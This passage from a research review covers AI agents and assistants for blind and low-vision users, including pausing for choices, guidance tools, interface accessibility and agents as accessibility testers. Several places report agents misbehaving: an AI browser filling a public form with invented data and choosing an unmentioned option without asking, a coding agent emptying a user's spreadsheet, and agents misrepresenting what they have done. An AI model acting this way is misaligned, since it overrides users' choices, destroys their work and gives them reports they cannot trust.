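2. The model answers a set of questions about the task, such as whether several options fit the request or whether the request is incomplete. If any answer is yes, the ambiguity indicator *A* is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
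3. The model judges whether it has gathered enough detail for the user to make an informed choice. If so, the information indicator *I* is 1.

The next move then depends on the two indicators:

$$\text{next move} = \begin{cases} \text{continue} & \text{if } A = 0 \\ \text{gather more details} & \text{if } A = 1 \text{ and } I = 0 \\ \text{pause and ask} & \text{if } A = 1 \text{ and } I = 1 \end{cases}$$

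When several waters have the same price, Morae collects details such as flavours and ratings. It then plays a tone and presents the options as labelled buttons that a screen reader can announce. It also plays different sounds when it clicks, types and finishes.

The researchers tested Morae on 256 tasks from the field study, half of which contained an open choice. To succeed, the agent had to pause at exactly the right step on those tasks and finish the others without pausing. The researchers compared Morae with Operator, OpenAI's agent at the time, and with a version that was only told to pause when the user's preference was unclear.

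| | Success with an open choice | Success without one | Share of pauses that were right | Share of needed pauses made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple instruction | 18.0% | 33.1% | 60.0% | 18.6% |
| Operator | 50.8% | 55.5% | 58.7% | 59.1% |
| Morae | 65.6% | 44.8% | 59.7% | 69.8% |

Telling the model to pause had little effect, much as telling language models to weigh their own confidence barely changed how often they declined to answer. Morae's questions worked far better, but Morae still missed three in ten necessary pauses, and four in ten of the pauses it made were unnecessary or mistimed.

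### Interruptions and unseen choices

Overall, Morae succeeded on 55.2% of the tasks and Operator on 53.1%, but this lead depends on the mix of tasks. Morae did 14.8 points better on tasks with an open choice and 10.7 points worse on the others, so it leads only if more than 42% of tasks offer such a choice. The researchers set the share at 50%, but in their earlier field study they had found open choices in 182 of the 576 feasible requests, or 32%. With that mix, Operator would have led by 54.0% to 51.4%.

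This calculation treats all failures as equally bad. If missing an open choice is at least 1.6 times as bad as failing another task, Morae is the better agent even with the field study's mix. Booking a flight on the wrong day would easily be that bad, though choosing an unwanted flavour of water probably would not. A sensible agent would consider how much a choice matters, as well as whether one exists, before deciding to pause. Peng and colleagues similarly propose a lower threshold for pausing at a payment than for scrolling.

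Ten other blind or low-vision people tried Morae, Operator and TaxyAI on nine tasks in an online shop, Google Calendar and Google Docs.

| Average per participant | Morae | Operator | TaxyAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 5.5 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Choices that matched the user's preference | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Time on a task | 129 s | 87 s | 56 s |

The pauses made each task longer, but fewer tasks failed. If the times are averages over all nine tasks, participants spent almost the same time per completed task with Morae (about 212 seconds) as with Operator (about 200).

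All ten participants preferred Morae, partly because of its pauses and partly because it worked in the user's own browser. Operator worked in a remote browser and showed the user pictures of it, so participants couldn't use their own screen readers to check what it had done. Even an agent that never paused might have compared better with Morae if screen readers could read its results.

Participants also disagreed about how often an agent should interrupt. One was comfortable letting it proceed alone but thought others would want more pauses, and suggested a setting for this. Another wanted to hear how confident the agent was in the options it suggested. Hearing this would help only if the stated confidence were accurate, and it often wasn't in the tests described earlier.

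### Guiding the user instead of acting

If the user presses the keys, an assistant can't make a choice without the user knowing. *From Struggle to Success* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes AskEase, an add-on for the NVDA screen reader that explains how to do a task and leaves the user to do it.

When someone asks AskEase a question, it captures the program's name and version and a screenshot with the focused item outlined. It looks up relevant software manuals and returns numbered keyboard steps, which the user can move through with shortcuts without leaving the program. If a step doesn't work, the user presses another key, and AskEase checks which keys the person pressed and what the screen reader said, then suggests another way.

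The researchers first tried 45 tasks themselves with the display turned off. GPT-5's first set of instructions was enough for 18 of them. With up to three rounds of further help, the researchers completed 43. One of the two failures was drawing a circle in Paint, which required dragging the mouse. An answer took about ten seconds and cost half a US cent.

Twelve blind people then did unfamiliar tasks in Word or Excel. Each had 20 minutes for two tasks with AskEase and 20 minutes for two similar tasks with their usual tools, mostly chatbots and search engines. They completed an average of 1.5 tasks with AskEase and 0.5 with the other tools. They also rated their effort and frustration about 1.5 points lower with AskEase on a seven-point scale.

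Much of this advantage probably comes from the information AskEase collects automatically. Only two participants told their usual tools that they used a screen reader or asked for non-visual instructions, so the tools tended to give instructions for using a mouse. Someone who explains their situation well to an ordinary chatbot might get better help than the study suggests, but having to explain it every time is part of the burden.

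The study's only comparison between AskEase and an agent was accidental. One participant, a programmer, used a coding agent as his usual tool and finished both Excel tasks in under eight minutes without opening Excel. With AskEase, he finished only one in 20 minutes. But the coding agent also turned his spreadsheet into an empty file, and he had to make a copy by hand before he could continue. The six people who completed both tasks with AskEase took about nine minutes per task on average. Guidance is therefore too slow for routine jobs that an agent does reliably, but more attractive when a mistake could destroy something.

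Guidance can be wrong too. AskEase sometimes described menus that didn't exist, and it told one participant to use a shortcut that was already assigned to another program. Users will usually notice such errors at once, because the screen reader doesn't announce what the instructions led them to expect. A wrong formula is more dangerous because it can produce a believable number. AskEase gave another participant a formula that referred to the wrong cell. Having users carry out the steps protects against errors in finding a control, but much less against errors in what they type into it.

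### What users asked for

In interviews after the OLLA study, participants described wanting an agent for more than completing whole tasks. They wanted it to explain an unfamiliar screen before anyone acted, including how a chart, menu or dialog box related to their goal. They also wanted help when they were already stuck. One participant said they sometimes needed only to hear where they were, which options were available and what to do next.

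For actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting content or changing settings, they wanted the agent to say what it planned and let them approve, change or stop it. "I want it to ask me before clicking something important," one said. This differs from Morae's pause, which is for choices that are still open. A user who has specified every detail of a payment may still want to confirm it before the agent sends the money. A tester should check both kinds of pause, because an agent that asks about flavours may still send a payment without asking.

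Asking a user to approve an action is useful only if the question contains what the user needs to know. A blind user can catch a mistake when the agent asks "Pay 84 euros to Anna Berg from your savings account?", but "Continue?" gives them very little to check. Participants in Peng and colleagues' field study wanted a similar check after the action, in which the agent states the result and the user accepts or undoes it.

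Some participants hoped to need the agent less over time. One OLLA user said that if it explained how a program was organised, "I can learn to do it myself the next time." A participant in Chen and colleagues' study, who had repeatedly given up on the programming tool VS Code, thought he might now be able to learn it. Neither study tested whether people could later repeat a task without help. Researchers could easily test this by asking participants to do the same task a week later with the assistant turned off.

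The OLLA users were happy, though, to delegate tedious work such as formatting documents, managing files and installing screen-reader add-ons, without learning to do it themselves. The same person may want a lesson in Excel but prefer that the agent reformat 40 headings for them, so an agent should offer both to teach tasks and to do them.

### Results for newer agents

No published study with blind users covers the most capable agents of late 2026. The evidence on newer systems consists of one small benchmark, a single-person trial and some research on the websites and apps that agents use.

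*Navigation Alone Is Not Enough* (Patapati, 2026) introduces NeXUI, a benchmark of 225 tasks in which an agent must explain every step in words suited to a screen-reader user. In 43 of the tasks, the agent must also stop for approval, for example after filling in a payment but before sending it. On a set of 25 tasks, Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 11, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 10, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite completed 1. The one-task difference between Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash is too small to show that the newer model is better.

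The low success rates may be partly due to the test's design. The models received text about each page but no screenshots, and NeXUI accepts only one recorded route to each goal, so an agent that found another valid route would fail. The published scores also don't show separately how often each model stopped before a payment, which is what a buyer would most want to know.

*"Zooming In" on Agentic Web Browsers as Assistive Technologies* (Colazzo and Anzillotti, 2026) describes a session in late May 2026 in which a low-vision computer engineer used Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, by voice. He enjoyed the conversation and was optimistic about the technology. But Comet filled in a form on a public administration website with invented data without asking him, and on a shopping site it chose a product option that it hadn't mentioned. It also made no sound during one long delay, and he could tell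 it was still working only because he saw a coloured animation at the edge of the page and understood how such systems behave. One session isn't enough to tell how common these problems are, but a commercial agent still had them nine months after GPT-5's release.

Agents also give false reports to users who aren't blind. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) analyses complaints from the general public, including some about agents that misrepresent what they have done. It notes that users must either rely on the agent's report or inspect the record of its actions.

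Some evidence suggests that talking to a browser can work better than using a screen reader. *Conversational AI for Digital Accessibility* (Esposito, Lanzilotti and colleagues, 2026) compared the two with 30 blind and low-vision people. Participants had more success and a better experience with the conversational prototype, according to *AI agents promise digital independence, but what does the research actually show?* in the newsletter A11y explained (2026). The result may not hold for commercial agents, which have to work on any website.

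Agents may also fail on inaccessible websites, where blind people most need them. A11y explained reports a September 2026 study by AudioEye that covered 1,560 attempts on six websites. On the site with the most accessibility problems, agents completed 31% of tasks before the problems were fixed and 96% afterwards. AudioEye sells accessibility services, so it has an interest in that result, but the result is plausible because many agents read the same labels as screen readers.

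Those labels are often missing from the material used to train and test agents. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined two large collections of Android screens. In the one from 2024, 57% of the items that needed a description had one, but only 27% of the controls for entering information did. The example tasks also tended to use the better-labelled buttons. A benchmark built from such tasks could overestimate how well an agent works in a badly labelled app, so testers should include some apps that participants can't operate with a screen reader alone.

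### Whether the assistant's own interface works

A blind person can't use an agent if their screen reader can't reach its Start button. *A Preliminary Evaluation of Generative AI Tools for Blind Users* (Leporini, Buzzi and Della Penna, 2025) tested four chatbots with the JAWS screen reader. Three blind and two sighted accessibility experts wrote a prompt, read the answer, asked a follow-up question and copied a response.

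| | Announced that it was working | Read the answer aloud automatically | Moving between answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | Yes | Headings such as "You said" |
| Copilot | No | Yes | Headings such as "You said" |
| Gemini | Yes | No | Headings containing the question |
| Perplexity | Sometimes | No | No headings |

The experts found all four generally usable, but going back to an earlier answer took many keystrokes, and the Copy buttons didn't indicate which answer they would copy. Lighthouse, an automatic accessibility checker, nevertheless gave every site a score above 90%, so such a score is weak evidence that a product is comfortable to use. The test involved very experienced screen-reader users, and beginners would probably have had more trouble.

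Companies have changed these interfaces since, and some changes have made them harder to use with a screen reader. In July 2026, a user on a forum for blind people reported no longer being able to reliably turn on Deep Research or Agent Mode on ChatGPT's website (Darren12, 2026, *Serious accessibility regressions in ChatGPT with VoiceOver and NVDA*). NVDA read out the menu items, but pressing Enter often activated the microphone instead of selecting one. Others confirmed the problem, and some got around it by simulating a mouse click. Users who didn't know this workaround may have been unable to use the agent. These are individual reports, and OpenAI may have fixed the fault since.

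Other, equally informal complaints report similar problems. In *ChatGPT Atlas Accessibility*, a page from the podcast Double Tap, the accessibility specialist Taylor Arndt gives OpenAI's Atlas browser one out of ten for screen-reader access. PageLive, a project developing a browser extension to fix such problems, lists barriers on Anthropic's claude.ai, including that the site doesn't announce when an answer is complete.

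Programmers who use screen readers have similar difficulties with AI coding tools. *Characterizing Visual Accessibility Issues in AI Developer Tools* (2026) collects reports of continuously streamed text making screen readers freeze or skip lines. Animated status messages also trigger useless speech. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, now has a screen-reader mode. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the mode replaces the visual layout with labelled text, turns menus into numbered lists and rings a bell when the agent needs the user. Users have to turn the mode on themselves, so blind users must first learn that it exists.

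A buyer can ask for a vendor's accessibility report, but coverage is patchy. *A Protocol for Evaluating the Accessibility of AI-Generated Educational Materials* (2026) found none for ChatGPT, one for the iPhone version of Claude's business app and one for Gemini's website. Even a good report covers only the version tested. A more useful check is to have a screen-reader user start the agent, give it a task, interrupt it halfway, answer one of its questions and find the result, and repeat this after each major update.

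## Deciding whether software can stand in for disabled testers

Retesting an assistant after every update takes a lot of disabled people's time, and many of the studies with blind users described so far had 20 participants or fewer. Software could repeat the same test every night. Some researchers therefore want agents to imitate disabled users, and others have built programs that look for accessibility faults directly.

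### Sixty tasks for people and agents

Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues gave agents the same 60 tasks as their sighted, blind and low-vision participants. The tasks came from help articles, forums and an existing benchmark. Some tasks, such as bookmarking a web page, needed only one program, while others needed several, such as making a screen recording of a calculation and inserting the video into a PowerPoint slide. An attempt succeeded if it reached a specified end state.

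The sighted participants succeeded in 99% of their attempts and took 92 seconds on average, while the blind and low-vision participants succeeded in 85% and took 211 seconds. The researchers then tested the September 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model Qwen3-VL-32B.

| Tasks completed, out of 60 | Normal | Keyboard only | Screen magnified to 150% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 25 | 17 |
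| Qwen3-VL-32B | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Claude normally completed 78% of the tasks, close to the rate for blind and low-vision participants, but it used a mouse. With only a keyboard, it completed about half as many, even though the researchers allowed it twice as many steps. It also had trouble with different tasks than the participants did.

| Type of task | Blind and low-vision participants | Claude, keyboard only |
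|---|---|---|
| System settings and files | 94% | 75% |
| Web browsing | 93% | 50% |
| Document editing | 88% | 58% |
| Media | 83% | 8% |
| Work across programs | 66% | 17% |

The paper gives conflicting figures for some categories, and the ones used here add up to its totals. A designer who relied on the agent would conclude that blind people can hardly use a media player, but the participants succeeded in five out of six attempts at media player tasks.

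The researchers sort the agents' problems into three gaps:

- **Perception:** The agent doesn't get the information a user would have. In the magnified view, the control it needed was often just off the screen.
- **Reasoning:** The agent loses track of the task. It sometimes found the right document and stopped, as if finding it had been the goal. When it was stuck in one part of a magnified screen, it couldn't work out which way to move.
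- **Action:** The agent carries out steps badly. It used few keyboard shortcuts and often left out the last step, such as pressing Save.

Qwen's failures were more basic. With only a keyboard, it kept switching between windows, looking for a program it never found. In the magnified view, it clicked where the controls would have been on the full screen.

Newer agents would probably complete more of the tasks. That would make them better assistants, but not necessarily better substitutes for blind testers, because a substitute has to fail where blind people fail.

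### Why a keyboard-only agent isn't a screen-reader user

The researchers ran the NVDA screen reader during the keyboard-only test, but the agent received screenshots of the whole screen before and after each action. It didn't receive NVDA's speech or the accessibility tree. A blind person using a screen reader, by contrast, hears one item at a time and can't see the rest of the screen.

This difference can make software seem more or less accessible than it is. The agent can use the screenshot to get past an unlabelled button that might stop a blind user. When NVDA announces that a dialog box has opened, a blind user knows to deal with it first, but the agent often kept sending commands to the wrong window.

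The agent also typed about three and a half times as many characters per task as the blind and low-vision participants, partly because it entered long text commands where they would look through folders and menus. Testing with an agent that avoids a menu can't show whether the menu is hard to use. After a mistake, participants usually corrected the last step, whereas the agent often started again. Participants also tended to repeat an action to make sure it had worked, but the agent seldom did.

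Claude also cost more per attempt than paying participants did. Its 180 attempts cost about $3,060, or $17 each, while an average attempt by a blind or low-vision person cost about $1.76 at the study's rate of $30 an hour. The participant figure leaves out recruitment, screen reader setup and the researchers' time, and the price of running a model can fall quickly. Qwen cost nothing beyond the use of the laboratory's own servers.

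A program can at least record what a screen reader says. For *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026), researchers wrote an add-on that saved the NVDA screen reader's announcements and their times while another program moved through the cookie notices on web pages. They restarted NVDA for every page to clear the previous page from its memory. This method records what a blind visitor would hear on thousands of pages, but it doesn't show whether the visitor would understand it.

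### Browser agents as accessibility testers

An agent doesn't have to imitate a disabled tester if it can find faults directly. In *Can Browser Agents Detect Accessibility Issues?*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can do this, using A11yDetectBench, a benchmark they built at Microsoft. It uses working copies of four web applications: an online shop, the shop's administration pages, the programming site GitLab and a Reddit forum.

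Three reviewers with at least two years' experience of accessibility testing looked for faults, and two of them had to agree on each one. They settled on 121 faults of four kinds: links that had an unclear purpose or didn't work properly, controls that couldn't be operated from the keyboard, error or status messages that weren't properly communicated, and problems with focus, the marker that shows which control will respond to the next key press.

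The benchmark turns these faults into 686 tasks:

- **Single faults (363 tasks):** Each fault appears in three versions. For example, the keyboard couldn't reach GitLab's "Collapse sidebar" control. The easiest version names the control and the check, the next names only the check, and the hardest says only to look for keyboard problems.
- **Repaired controls (121 tasks):** The reviewers fixed each fault, so the right answer is that the agent found nothing wrong.
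- **Lists (202 tasks):** The agent must list every fault of a certain kind on a page.

A report counts only if the control, the check and the problem all match the reviewers' record. The researchers ran each task three times with GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6. The table shows the results for GPT-5.5. Its last two columns come from list tasks that named the check.

| Kind of fault | Found when told where to look | Found when told only the kind | Repaired controls judged correctly | Listed faults: share found | Listed faults: share of reports that were right |
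|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | 85% | 30% | 92% | 44% | 35% |
| Focus | 81% | 10% | 98% | 15% | 17% |
| Errors and status | 68% | 36% | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Links | 65% | 35% | 89% | 56% | 73% |

GPT-5.5 seldom reported a fault in a repaired control when the task pointed to that control, but it gave many false alarms when it had to find faults on its own. On a page with 20 controls that had focus faults, an agent with these rates would find three of them and report about 15 other problems that didn't match the reviewers' list. Some of those could be real faults that the reviewers missed, but a developer would have to check them all.

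The best model depended on the kind of fault. Kimi-K2.6 found 93% of the link faults when told where to look, compared with 65% for GPT-5.5. But Kimi-K2.6 correctly judged only 69% of the repaired focus controls.

Chen and colleagues also tested what was limiting the agents. Doubling the number of steps made little consistent difference, and adding the official explanation of the keyboard rule made GPT-5.5 worse. A simple program that pressed the Tab key repeatedly and recorded which controls it reached helped most. With that record, GPT-5.2 found 67% of the keyboard-navigation faults instead of 10%, and the share of its reports that were correct rose from 47% to 88%. The models seem to have known the rule well enough but been poor at collecting the evidence, which ordinary software can do for them.

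### Comparison with rule-based checkers

Developers have long used checkers such as axe, which compare a page with fixed rules. These tools can detect that an image has no text description, but not whether an existing description makes sense. *Flow-A11y* (2026) cites estimates that they reliably detect about 30% to 57% of real failures to meet the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines.

A11yDetectBench includes no results for rule-based checkers, but two other studies compare them with agents. In *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing*, Mishra, Karthik and colleagues (2026) used a separate agent for each guideline requirement, with instructions and tools for that requirement, and compared the agents' findings with expert audits of 11 scholarly platforms. In *InterA11y*, Zhong, Mallavarapu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that combines detailed instructions with programs that operate the page.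 They tested it on 197 cases from 54 real web pages, covering ten requirements that often need interaction to test.

| Study | Tool | Faults found | Reports that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | Their agents | 86% | 56% |
| Mishra and colleagues | axe | 36% | 90% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Their agent | 79% | 93% |
| Zhong and colleagues | General-purpose web agents | 36% at best | About 77% |

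In the first study, the agents found 67 of the 78 faults in the audits, but they also made about 50 reports that the audits didn't support. axe found 28 and made about three such reports. The agents' real accuracy may be better, because an audit doesn't necessarily list every fault on a page. They were particularly useful for keyboard problems, finding nine of the ten faults that both axe and a model working without interaction had missed.

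Zhong and colleagues' results suggest that a specialised agent can find many more faults without many more false alarms. But the results cover only ten requirements, and other researchers haven't yet replicated them.

Rule-based checkers also give false alarms. On a harder set of 682 test cases, Zhong and colleagues found that an average of 36% of the reports from 11 such checkers were wrong, and only axe made no false reports. The results of checkers based on language models depended heavily on the model. For one of them, the share of false reports varied by 26.5 percentage points between models. A developer who changes the model inside such a checker should therefore test the checker again.

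### Imitating people with low vision

Software can detect that a button has no label without knowing what a particular person can see, but it needs that knowledge to judge whether someone can make out a photo. In *Not There Yet*, Natalie, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked 40 people with low vision to describe up to 25 pictures and answer six multiple-choice questions about each. Participants answered 60% of the questions correctly on average, but individual scores ranged from 0% to 99%. The researchers then told GPT-4o (November 2024 version) to answer as each participant would.

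| What GPT-4o received | Answers that matched the participant's |
|---|---|
| No information about the person's sight | 59% |
| The diagnosis, or a detailed account of the person's sight | 59% |
| The person's answers about one other picture | 59% |
| An account of the person's sight and answers about one other picture | Up to 70% |
| An instruction to act as a blind person | 35% |

Describing someone's eyesight to GPT-4o gained nothing over ignoring it. The model matched the participants' answers 59% of the time, and a program that always gave the correct answer would match them about 60% of the time, because that is how often the participants were right. In one response, the model described plates, food and background tiles that a person with the stated impairment probably couldn't have made out. When told to act as a blind person, it answered every question with "I can't tell".

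Even the best simulation of a person with low vision got three in ten answers wrong. It also needed answers from the person it was imitating, so a developer would still have to recruit people with low vision. Collecting the minimum information took about 15 minutes per person. Natalie and colleagues present such simulations as a possible aid in early design and warn against using them to replace research with users.

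Newer models have the same problem. For *Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026), Jiawei Chen gave Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and 11 open models clear photos and a description of a viewer's blurred vision. At the strongest blur, people could only guess what the photos showed, but models given only the description of the blur still named 84% to 98% of the objects. When Chen blurred the photos instead, accuracy fell in all 14 models, and in seven it fell as much as it did in people.

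Chen also gave the three leading models the eye-test results and diagnoses of 56 people with low vision, and asked the models to read smaller and smaller print as each person would. None predicted these people's reading limits better than a simple rule that assumes people can read print as small as the letters they can identify on an eye chart. On average, that rule was off by one and a half lines on the chart. It fails most clearly for some people with damage to the centre of the retina, who can identify single letters but can't read a sentence of the same size. The models made the same mistake. Filtering the image to match each person's vision got the group average about right in most models, but predicted individuals' limits less accurately than the rule did.

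A simulation can also look accurate by coincidence. In earlier research on subtitles, all 19 deaf and hard of hearing viewers preferred two lines of text to three, compared with 14 of 27 hearing English speakers. The three leading models chose two lines for every simulated viewer, deaf or hearing, and also when given no description of a viewer. A developer who tested only simulated deaf viewers would have thought the models simulated them accurately.

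Simulated users also cause problems in ordinary design research. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) examined 12 simulations of real studies and found misleading predictions of where people would click first. It also found that giving the model a defined persona made only a superficial difference.

### Dividing the work

Automation works best for faults that people have already defined. A developer can run axe after every change to the code, use a program to check that the Tab key reaches every control, and save what the screen reader announces. Once people have photographed 100 medicine labels and recorded the correct doses, software can retest the assistant on them after each update. Running these checks before a session with disabled testers also keeps them from spending the hour on unlabeled controls.

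Disabled people are still needed to decide what counts as a fault. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues had confirmed that every task in their study could be done with a keyboard. Yet all eight blind and low-vision participants failed to record a chosen area of the screen, because it required complicated shortcuts they didn't know. All eight sighted participants did it by dragging the mouse. A checker that tested only for keyboard access would have passed the task. Mishra and colleagues also cite research showing that blind people have problems on the web that the guidelines don't cover.

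People are also needed to judge how serious a fault is. A missing label may count as one error whether it is on a decorative icon or a Pay button, but only the missing Pay label stops someone from buying food. A tester can explain whether there is a way around a fault, how long it takes and whether they would give up. Deaf viewers' ratings showed how much caption delay mattered, though the standard metrics left it out. Blind participants in Kodandaram and colleagues' study asked for kinds of help that a success rate doesn't measure.

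One tester isn't enough, because the eight blind and low-vision participants had success rates ranging from 72% to 90% and average times per task ranging from 133 to 277 seconds. A single simulated "blind user" would hide this variation. It could also do harm, since *NeuroDivSim* (2026) cites research in which disability simulations led people to think less of disabled people's abilities.

Automated checks and testing by disabled people can support each other. If a blind tester finds that an assistant doesn't announce when its answer is ready, a developer can write a check for that announcement and run it after every update. The testers can then spend their next session on new features and on problems that no check covers yet.
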